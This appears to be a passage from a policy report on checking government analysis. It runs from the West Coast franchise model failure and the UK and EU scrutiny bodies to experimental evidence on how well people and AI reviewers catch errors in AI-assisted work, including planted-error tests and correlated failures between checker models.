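Nobody could produce a record of an audit of the model itself. The analysts who built it seem to have thought someone else was responsible for checking whether its results made sense. The National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012) also judged the quality assurance inadequate.

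Five days before the announcement, Virgin sent the department a critical report from a firm of financial advisers. An official reviewed the report so that the department could assure the minister that nothing in it prevented her from approving the award. Given that purpose, the official would have known which answer the department wanted. The minister approved the award on 14 August.

### Is it built correctly, and is it the right model?

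The heads of the civil service asked Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's most senior official, whether other departments had similar weaknesses. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) counted just under 500 "business-critical" models, meaning models that drive major decisions or in which an error could cause serious financial, legal or reputational harm. Departments reported that nearly all of these had undergone basic testing and review by a colleague, and that about a third had been formally audited.

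After the review, the Treasury set up a working group that wrote the first AQuA Book, published in 2015. Both that edition and the current one, which the Government Analysis Function published in 2025, distinguish verification, which means checking whether the analysis meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether it suits its intended purpose.

The missing price conversion was a failure of verification, and a second analyst could have found it by following one figure through the model. Validation would have raised the separate problem that colleagues had not developed the model for sizing loans, which the project team knew early on. Even a model without errors can be unsuitable for the task. Macpherson's review calls it "dangerously tempting" to assume that a model that worked for one project will suit a similar one.

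The distinction is also useful for AI-assisted plans. Looking up a reference verifies that the study exists. But a chatbot could accurately summarise ten real studies of school size, all from large cities, and the summary would still be a poor guide to closing schools in rural Norway. A checker has to know what the plan is for to notice this problem.

Macpherson also recommended that one named person be responsible for each model throughout its life, and that advice to ministers summarise the checks behind the figures. On the West Coast competition, responsibility had passed from one part of the department to another, and witnesses disagreed about who had held it in between. Naming one person gives analysts someone to tell when they are worried about a model, though it does not itself find errors.

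Checks are supposed to be proportionate to the risk. A colleague's check may be enough for a simple calculation with minor consequences, while a new and complicated model behind a large contract may need outside auditors. The review distinguishes a thorough audit of a model's calculations, which a department will probably need only once, from a quicker check that the results are reasonable, which it needs every time it uses the model. For an AI system, the thorough audit may have to be repeated because the supplier can change the model afterwards.

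### How well departments complied

*The Macpherson Review Progress After 5 Years*, by the Government Actuary's Department, describes "lots of immediate activity" after the review, with some departments publishing lists of their critical models. The effort then faded. By January 2022, only nine of 17 departments had published such a list since the review, and only four had updated theirs in the previous five years, according to the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022). The National Audit Office also searched for public information on 75 critical models and found none for 45.

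A close review of 12 models in four departments found that a second analyst had usually checked the work. However, that analyst tended to be in the same team as the first, and it was not always clear who had done what. The sample is too small to describe the whole government, but it suggests that departments met the requirement for a separate checker in the easiest way available, by asking a close colleague.

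In one department's accounts for 2020–21, the auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two models that nobody had independently verified. The department corrected both errors before publishing. The outside audit caught these errors, but auditors who examine accounts once a year will not see most of the figures that go into policy advice. The National Audit Office could not find any single body responsible for making sure that departments followed the guidance.

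Some departments have since found better arrangements. The tax authority has a small team that reviews a sample of critical models from across the organisation, and the energy department trains checkers on a deliberately sabotaged model. Departments can also buy expert reviews from the Government Actuary's Department, which advertises them in *How we wrote the AQuA book* (2025).

### When the analysis comes from AI

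The current AQuA Book treats most AI systems as "black boxes", models whose workings are hidden or hard to explain. Checkers cannot trace a figure through such a model, so the Government Analysis Function puts more weight on testing its output. It says analysts should hold back some data to test the finished model, compare generative AI output with answers they know to be correct, consider automatic alerts for unusual behaviour, and plan regular reviews in case performance declines. The person who approves the work must confirm that somebody has dealt with the risks.

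This advice is sound for a system that does the same task thousands of times, such as the asylum summary tool, because experts can test it on a sample. It is harder to apply to a policy paper that an official drafts once with a chatbot, because the official has no set of right answers to compare it with. If the official recognises the chatbot's work as analysis, the general rules still apply, including the requirement for a separate checker. Urgent work can follow a shorter procedure.

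The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) requires less of the checker. Its suggestions include testing by outside experts and by people independent of the project team, but teams choose which ones suit them. Its only remedy for hallucinations is a policy that users should check the system's output for accuracy. The toolkit classes this as "transference", meaning that the risk passes to somebody else.

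Another part of the same government had already explained why telling users that they are responsible may not work. Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) describes a hypothetical analyst who has to write an urgent briefing on an unfamiliar policy. She looks over a chatbot's answer quickly for obvious mistakes and pastes it in, and colleagues are citing it before anyone discovers that it is wrong. Being told that she was responsible would not have given her more time or knowledge.

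Under the 2026 toolkit, teams also score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact and multiply the two, much as Tromsø's working group did. Any loss above £1 million gets the top score for impact, and any likelihood below 5% gets the bottom score. A 4% chance of an £800 million error, which has an expected cost of £32 million, therefore scores 5 (1 × 5). A near-certain loss of less than £10,000 also scores 5 (5 × 1). Teams may weight the scores, and a department with large budgets would be wise to set the top impact band much higher.

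### A budget office with its own forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the British government's economic forecast rather than just reviewing it. Until 2010 the Treasury produced the forecast, and its ministers had an interest in optimistic numbers. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave the OBR complete discretion over how it does the work and a right to any government information it reasonably needs. The OBR is not allowed to examine alternative policies, which helps to keep it out of party politics.

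A committee of three leads the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which has a few dozen civil servants. The committee first settles its view of growth, inflation and wages. Tax and welfare departments put those figures into their own detailed models, and OBR staff question the results. The Treasury then submits estimates of what each new policy will cost, which the OBR can accept, send back or publicly dispute. After several rounds, usually over about ten weeks, the OBR publishes a forecast on the day of the Budget and takes responsibility for every number.

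The OBR thus depends on models and information that belong to the people it checks. In October 2024 it reported that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5 billion of pressure on departments' budgets before the forecast that March, and that it would have reached a materially different judgement if it had known. A legal right to information is of limited use if the reviewer does not know the information exists. The OBR also makes errors of its own. For years it was too optimistic about British productivity. It publishes regular comparisons of its forecasts with what happened, so outsiders can at least see how large its errors are.

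### The budget without a forecast

Kwasi Kwarteng became Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, on 6 September 2022. The Office for Budget Responsibility sent him a draft forecast that day and offered to update it for his plans. He did not take up the offer, and on 23 September he announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year without a forecast of their effect on the public finances. The law required two forecasts a year but did not require one for this announcement, which ministers called a "fiscal event" rather than a Budget.

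The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, and government borrowing costs rose so fast that the Bank of England stepped in to buy bonds. Kwarteng lost his job on 14 October, and his successor reversed most of the tax cuts. It is hard to say how much of this the missing forecast caused. Lenders might have panicked at an honest forecast too, and forced selling by pension funds made the fall in bond prices much worse. But without the OBR's forecast, investors had to guess the size of the problem, and the government seemed not to want to know it.

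The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 is a direct response to the September 2022 mini-budget. The Treasury must now ask the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) for a report before a minister announces measures to Parliament that cost at least 1% of GDP in any year, currently about £30 billion. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and produce a report as soon as it can. Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt, and the government's fiscal rules define temporary as intended to end within two years.

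Kwarteng's tax cuts would have been well over the threshold, and they were permanent. The help with energy bills that the same government had announced two weeks earlier would probably have been exempt. The Act does not let the OBR stop an announcement, and a determined Chancellor could ignore the duty to ask, though not without being noticed, and a critical report would follow. The threshold excludes nearly all individual policies, which is reasonable for a small office but means that a £20 billion mistake could go ahead unchecked until the next forecast.

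### A European board that can say no

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, has had a Regulatory Scrutiny Board since 2015. Commission departments normally write an impact assessment for an important proposal, comparing the options and their likely effects. The board reads the draft and gives it a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative one. It has typically given between a quarter and a half of assessments a negative opinion the first time, so its review is not a formality. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise the assessment and resubmit it. After a second, only the Commission's political leadership can let the proposal go ahead.

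In February 2022 the Commission proposed a law that makes large companies look for human rights and environmental abuses among their suppliers, even though the board had given the assessment two negative opinions in 2021. Elected and politically accountable leaders are entitled to decide on imperfect evidence that a law is worth having, and here the public could read the board's objections.

Three years later the Commission proposed to weaken the same law, along with rules on what companies must report. This time it wrote no impact assessment, arguing that businesses needed relief urgently, so the board had nothing to review. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in the way the Commission had prepared this proposal and two others, on farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission's rules allow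 exceptions for urgent cases, but she found that it had not properly justified or documented its use of them. She asked it to apply the rules predictably and consistently, though her recommendations are not binding.

The board's power to reject an assessment is therefore weaker than it looks, because the Commission can avoid a negative opinion by not writing an assessment. Britain's exception is narrower. It covers only temporary measures that respond to an emergency, so a department could not use it to pass a permanent law by claiming urgency.

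### What would suit AI-assisted plans

| | OBR | Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Checker under the AQuA Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | A legal right to government information it reasonably needs | The draft assessment and supporting material from its authors | The analyst's work and records |
| Staff | A committee of three and a few dozen civil servants | Nine members, four of them from outside the Commission, with support staff | One or more analysts, often from the same team |
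| Publication | On the day of the Budget | After the Commission adopts the proposal | No general duty to publish the findings |
| Power to delay | None, but Parliament learns of a bypass | A negative opinion normally sends the draft back | Can report faults to the person who approves the work |

Reviewers of AI-assisted plans would gain most from copying the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in reaching their own answers. No unit could redo every plan in full, but it could redo the most important part. For a plan to close schools, a researcher who had not seen the draft could spend two days searching for evidence on school size, then compare the findings with the draft. This could uncover studies that the chatbot left out, which checking the draft's references would not do.

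Access would have to include prompts, chat logs and the version of the model. The case of the £9.5 billion that the Treasury kept back suggests that a right to ask for these is not enough. Departments should have to say, without being asked, which parts of a plan began with AI and what doubts their staff have raised. The duty would need to cover the people who did the research, since managers, like the chief constable in the West Midlands, may not know that the researchers used AI.

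The 2024 Act's treatment of bypasses would be the easiest feature to copy. A council or ministry could set out in advance which plans need a check, allow an exception only for temporary measures in an emergency, and have the reviewer notify elected members whenever somebody skips the check. The rule should cover plans that could seriously harm people or restrict their rights, not only expensive ones, because a list of military targets may cost little to draw up and the Birmingham ban cost very little public money.

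Findings on intelligence reports and target lists are harder to publish because the material is secret, whereas the OBR and the scrutiny board work mostly on plans that the public will see. Findings on secret material could go to a committee with security clearance.

### Sharing a tool with the people being checked

The OBR already maintains its main economic model jointly with the Treasury and relies on the tax authority's models for detail. It has remained independent while sharing these tools because its staff can read the equations, change the assumptions and overrule the result. They can do none of this with a commercial chatbot whose workings they cannot see. If a department and its reviewer use the same chatbot, and it tends to miss research in other languages, their work will share that gap, which is known as a correlated error.

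A reviewer from a different department, with a different manager and budget, might still check a draft with the same AI system that helped to write it. This could easily happen without anyone choosing it. Government Communications reports that its AI tool, Assist, serves more than 200 government organisations.

AI could still take over some of the reviewer's work. A good coding model may well find a fault such as a missing price conversion, which a person can then confirm by hand. Deciding whether a model built for one purpose should set the size of a loan is riskier to delegate, because the answer depends on how officials intend to use the result and on things they may not have written down. To learn how far to trust its tool, a unit could borrow the energy department's sabotaged model, give it to some checkers with the AI and some without, and see which faults each group misses.

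## Do reviewers catch AI errors? The experiments

In experiments on human review of AI work, researchers give people advice from an AI system, make some of it wrong, and record how often people follow the wrong advice. As in a training exercise with a sabotaged model, the researchers know where the faults are and can count how many each checker finds. Most of these experiments use short tasks with a known right answer, such as reading a scan or choosing between two job applicants. Experiments in which officials check a long AI-assisted policy paper are hard to find, so the evidence about plans like Tromsø's is mostly indirect.

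### Rules written before the evidence

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee algorithms. The weakest restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having somebody click a button. Others rely on an official's discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight by an official who can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs the other evidence, though none of them defines "meaningful".

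Green then looked at research on whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. American judges often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants and detained them instead. Police in London, by contrast, trusted a live facial recognition system too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify. However, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

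Green concluded that a human overseer can make a flawed algorithm look safe and take the blame when it fails. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without telling them what the human does. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Most of his own evidence comes from older systems that produce scores or matches, and a judge who overrides a score may be considering something the system ignores. But few agencies could have produced the evidence he asks for.

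### Following advice and absorbing bias

Public administration researchers Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some participants thought the prediction came from an algorithm, and others thought it came from a human expert. The researchers found no automation bias, since participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm. In a second experiment, participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether they thought an algorithm or a person had made it. The researchers ran a third experiment with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither automation bias nor the stereotype effect.

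This is mildly encouraging about officials, but the comparison was between advice from an expert and advice from a machine. An official who trusts a wrong prediction equally from either will still miss the error.

The European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany for an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already done sums or played a game about repaying a loan, and participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. About a third of participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from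 an AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. On their own they had favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, and the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

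Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, though most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The professionals rejected a lot of useful advice, and their decisions still reflected the AI's bias. A department that counted overrides as proof of real oversight, as some of the guidance in Green's survey suggests, would have wrongly judged their oversight effective. In the Commission's own summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

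### How far a wrong answer can pull an expert

Experiments with doctors show larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

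| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The study compared them with cases where the suggestion was right, so it probably exaggerates how much worse the radiologists did than they would have with no suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises an experiment with 223 health professionals that included a baseline without advice. Correct advice helped a great deal, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

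The figures also show what happens to a second opinion when both readers see the same suggestion. If each of two very experienced radiologists gets 54.5% of the misleading cases wrong, and their errors are otherwise unrelated, both will be wrong in

0.545 × 0.545 ≈ 30%

of those cases. When the suggestion is right, each errs 17.7% of the time and both err in about 3% of cases. A second reader who had never seen the suggestion would be much more useful, at no extra cost in staff time.

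### Does adding a person improve the result?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI.

In one of the experiments, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When they classified pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Across the experiments, people with the AI did better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also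 know when to distrust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI when it is right.

Results vary widely around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the oversight of AI, points out that the studies from 2022–23 alone show no overall effect in either direction. In *AutoAnalysis*, a successor to the original analysis that covers only generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) drew on 420 papers. They again found that AI helps people, by 0.53, and that people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Few of the experiments tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage.

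As AI improves, more official work will resemble the hotel review task, where adding a person made the result worse. Departments may still have good reason to keep the person, because these experiments mostly count every error equally, whereas a check on a target list exists mainly to catch the rare mistake that kills people. A reviewer who stops one mistaken strike is worth having, even if they slightly lower average accuracy.

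Better AI may also make reviewers lazier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters using a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

A more promising approach is to give people the parts of the work they do better than AI. In an exploratory comparison, the 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In one version, the AI handles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about hospital patients' records. Two systems were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a combined accuracy of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second only 29.6%. An agency that compared only accuracy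 would have missed this difference. The weakness of this approach is that nobody reviews the cases in which the AI is confident but wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can write down their own answers before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security flaws in software, cites research showing that this makes people less likely to over-rely on AI. Writing the answers down first also leaves a record, so a manager can see how often reviewers changed their answers after seeing the AI's and whether the changes were improvements.

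The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole task. A caseworker who judged an asylum claim from the transcript first would lose most of the 23 minutes that the Home Office's AI summaries saved. It would be more practical to do this only for a random sample of cases and for the few claims that matter most in a plan. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it when the AI is right.

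Making the AI's answer easy to check takes fewer resources. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone, and can otherwise increase it. An official can easily check a summary that gives page references. A fluent paragraph about why the summary is reliable doesn't help with checking, because it gives the official nothing to look up.

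### Planting errors

Departments seldom know how many errors their reviewers miss, and sometimes they assume a figure. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on American food aid, assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors they look at. Together they would fix 64% of the detectable errors. If reviewers corrected only 40% of the real errors they looked at, that share would fall to 32%.

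A department could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in copies of real documents. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives useful examples from scientific papers, including a number in the abstract that contradicts the results, a claim stronger than the evidence and a reversed conclusion. In Tromsø's school plan, a tester could have changed the share of rural capacity in use from 46% to 64% in the summary but not in the table.

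If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. A reviewer who finds six real errors at that rate has probably missed about four more. But with only 20 planted errors, the true rate could be anywhere between about 36% and 81%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to find than real ones.

Planting errors takes skilled staff time, and someone has to keep track of every error and remove it. A false figure that got into a published plan would be very hard to explain. Reviewers may also resent the test or spend their time looking for the planted errors. But planting errors may have a side benefit, because the experiment with recruiters suggests that people who expect mistakes may read more carefully.

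### An AI that argues for every option

An AI can also present arguments and leave the conclusion to the reader. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 people who reported illegal posts on a simulated social media site and had to choose which part of German criminal law each post broke. One group worked alone. A second group's AI recommended one legal provision and gave a reason. A third group's AI listed points for and against several provisions without recommending one. Each participant saw two illegal posts, and in the groups with AI, the assistance was correct for one and wrong for the other.

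When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the right provision more often than people who saw a recommendation. Their wrong choices also tended to be closer to the right provision, especially if the AI's error was a plausible near miss or too broad. Correct recommendations sped up decisions, but recommendations did not improve people's written reasons compared with working alone, and sometimes made them worse.

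This is close to an AI devil's advocate, except that the AI argues for the options as well as against them. That may make its objections harder to dismiss than those of a person assigned to object. A minister's adviser could ask a chatbot for the best case for each of four school structures before asking for any recommendation. This means more reading, and the adviser still has to check the facts in each argument. The participants chose from a fixed list of provisions, but in a real plan the best option may not be on the list.

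### AI reviewers and long documents

The best recent test of AI reviewers on long documents used scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general AI models and two commercial reviewing tools between March and June 2026. An AI judge decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions.

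| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 | About $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | Subscription |
| All systems together | 93 | – | – |

In June, an official could already get a useful review of a long paper for less than the price of a stamp. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a second review had to come from a different system to be useful. Labs have since released stronger models, which may well catch more errors.

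Reading the comments is the larger burden. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find 71 planted errors. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 43 hours, or more than four hours per paper. The comments that didn't identify planted errors may have concerned real flaws in the original papers or been wrong, and Litvak did not measure which. *To Err Is Human* (2025) took a sensible approach to this when testing another AI checker. It planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see what the checker missed, and had people verify the 316 problems the checker flagged in another 60 papers to see how many were real.

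The seven of Litvak's errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, he removed a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reader would ask whether they had left any out, but no system flagged this. Omissions also make AI summaries of asylum interviews hard to check, and the reviewers here were machines, which don't tire.

### Measuring whether two models fail together

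A second AI reviewer is only worth its cost if it catches errors the first one misses. A department can test this by giving two models the same 100 documents, each with one known error, and comparing which errors each model catches. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model B catches the error | Model B misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A catches the error | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Model A misses it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
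| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Model A misses 20% of the errors and Model B misses 25%. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%.

Fifteen percent of the errors get past both models, three times the 5% expected if their misses were independent. As a second reviewer, Model B misses 15 of the 20 errors that got past Model A, or 75%, compared with 25% of all errors.

Ghanem (2026) expresses this as a general formula in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. The chance that an error escapes is the product of the two separate failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases. In the table, the covariance is 15% − 5% = 10 percentage points. It is usually positive even when two checkers have had no contact, because some problems are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written by different people to the same specification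 and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

Litvak's 11 systems also missed some of the same errors. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that all 11 would miss a given error, found by multiplying their miss rates, would be about 0.015%. Among 100 errors, they would almost certainly have missed none in common, but they missed seven. Combining systems still raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, so their misses overlapped only partly. The gain came mostly from errors that a machine can find if it happens to check for them, and several more systems of the same kind would probably have missed the seven omissions too.

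Simple agreement between two checkers is a poor measure of how alike they are. Two models that are each 95% accurate must give the same answer at least 90% of the time, because both are usually right. In 2025 Kim and colleagues got round this by looking only at questions that both models answered wrongly and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Goel and colleagues, in the same year, adjusted agreement for what the models' accuracy alone would produce. In its simplest form the adjustment is

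(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

In the table, the models are both right or both wrong in 85 of 100 cases. From their accuracy alone, we would expect this in 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65% of cases. The adjusted score is (85 − 65) ÷ (100 − 65) ≈ 0.57, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give.

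The same adjustment is useful for judging human reviewers. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compared an automatic check with people's judgements of the same 60 outputs. One person agreed with the check on 63.3% of them, but the adjusted score was zero. The check passed 40 of the 60, so someone who approved 54 without regard to quality would be expected to agree with it 63.3% of the time.

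According to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A pair of strong models can still be safer than a pair of weak ones. Suppose two older models each miss 20% of errors and 6% get past both, while two newer models each miss 5% and 2.5% get past both. The newer pair lets fewer errors through, but its second model catches only half of what the first missed, compared with 70% for the older pair. A department might then do better to spend the money for the second model on a different kind of check.

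Ghanem also proposes a test for a department that uses one AI to write and another to check, which could reveal blind spots that an organisation chart would not show. The department gives the checker some errors that the writing system made and some that people planted independently. If the checker misses 60% of the first set and 30% of the second, it is twice as likely to miss the writing system's errors, which are the ones it is meant to catch. The two sets should be carefully matched for difficulty.

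### A second opinion or an outside record

If an official asks another chatbot whether a cited study is real, the answer is an opinion that may come from much the same training data as the citation. Looking the study up in a library catalogue checks it against a source that neither chatbot wrote. An AI tool can search the catalogue, as long as it gives the official the entry to open.

Such lookups can also be wrong. *GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citations, compared only titles, which it acknowledges can miss an invented reference that closely resembles a real paper and flag genuine works that databases index badly. A missing record is therefore a reason to look further, especially for old government reports and books in languages with few speakers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) accounts for ordinary mistakes by measuring how many citations had no match before chatbots existed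 and treating only the later increase as a sign of hallucination. This method can estimate how common hallucinated citations are across a literature, but an official cannot use it to tell whether a particular reference is fake.

Finding a book in a catalogue also doesn't show whether it supports the claim. A second model can help by pointing to a passage that seems to contradict the plan. AI opinions are most useful when they give a person something to verify, such as a passage the official can read.

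### Deadlines and loyalty

In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas an official who uses a good system may see a serious error once in several hundred documents. Each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less necessary. The experiment cannot show whether the radiologists were more alert than a caseworker who has used a summary tool for months, or less careful because no patient's health was at stake.

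The results of a trial in working clinics are less worrying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. The researchers see this as evidence that the doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring about copying, but the researchers did not plant wrong advice, so the trial did not test whether the doctors would have caught it.

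Experiments also reward people for being right, whereas officials, like many of the asylum caseworkers, may be under pressure to work quickly. A more alert reviewer would not have helped at Minab if commanders did see the warnings and bypass them.

The closest evidence on this problem comes from Gaudeul and colleagues, who interviewed 13 of the professionals from their experiment. The interviewees said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They were volunteers from hiring and banking, but the attitude would be familiar in a ministry. An official may notice that the evidence for a minister's favourite policy is weak and decide it is not their place to mention it.

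Departments could learn more by running experiments during ordinary work. The Home Office, for example, could randomly assign some caseworkers to judge a claim from the transcript before opening the AI summary, leave everyone's targets unchanged, and have specialists assess the decisions without knowing which group made them. To measure how many errors caseworkers catch, it could also slip altered summaries of closed cases into their training. It should not plant errors in live files, where an uncaught mistake could lead to somebody being wrongly refused asylum.
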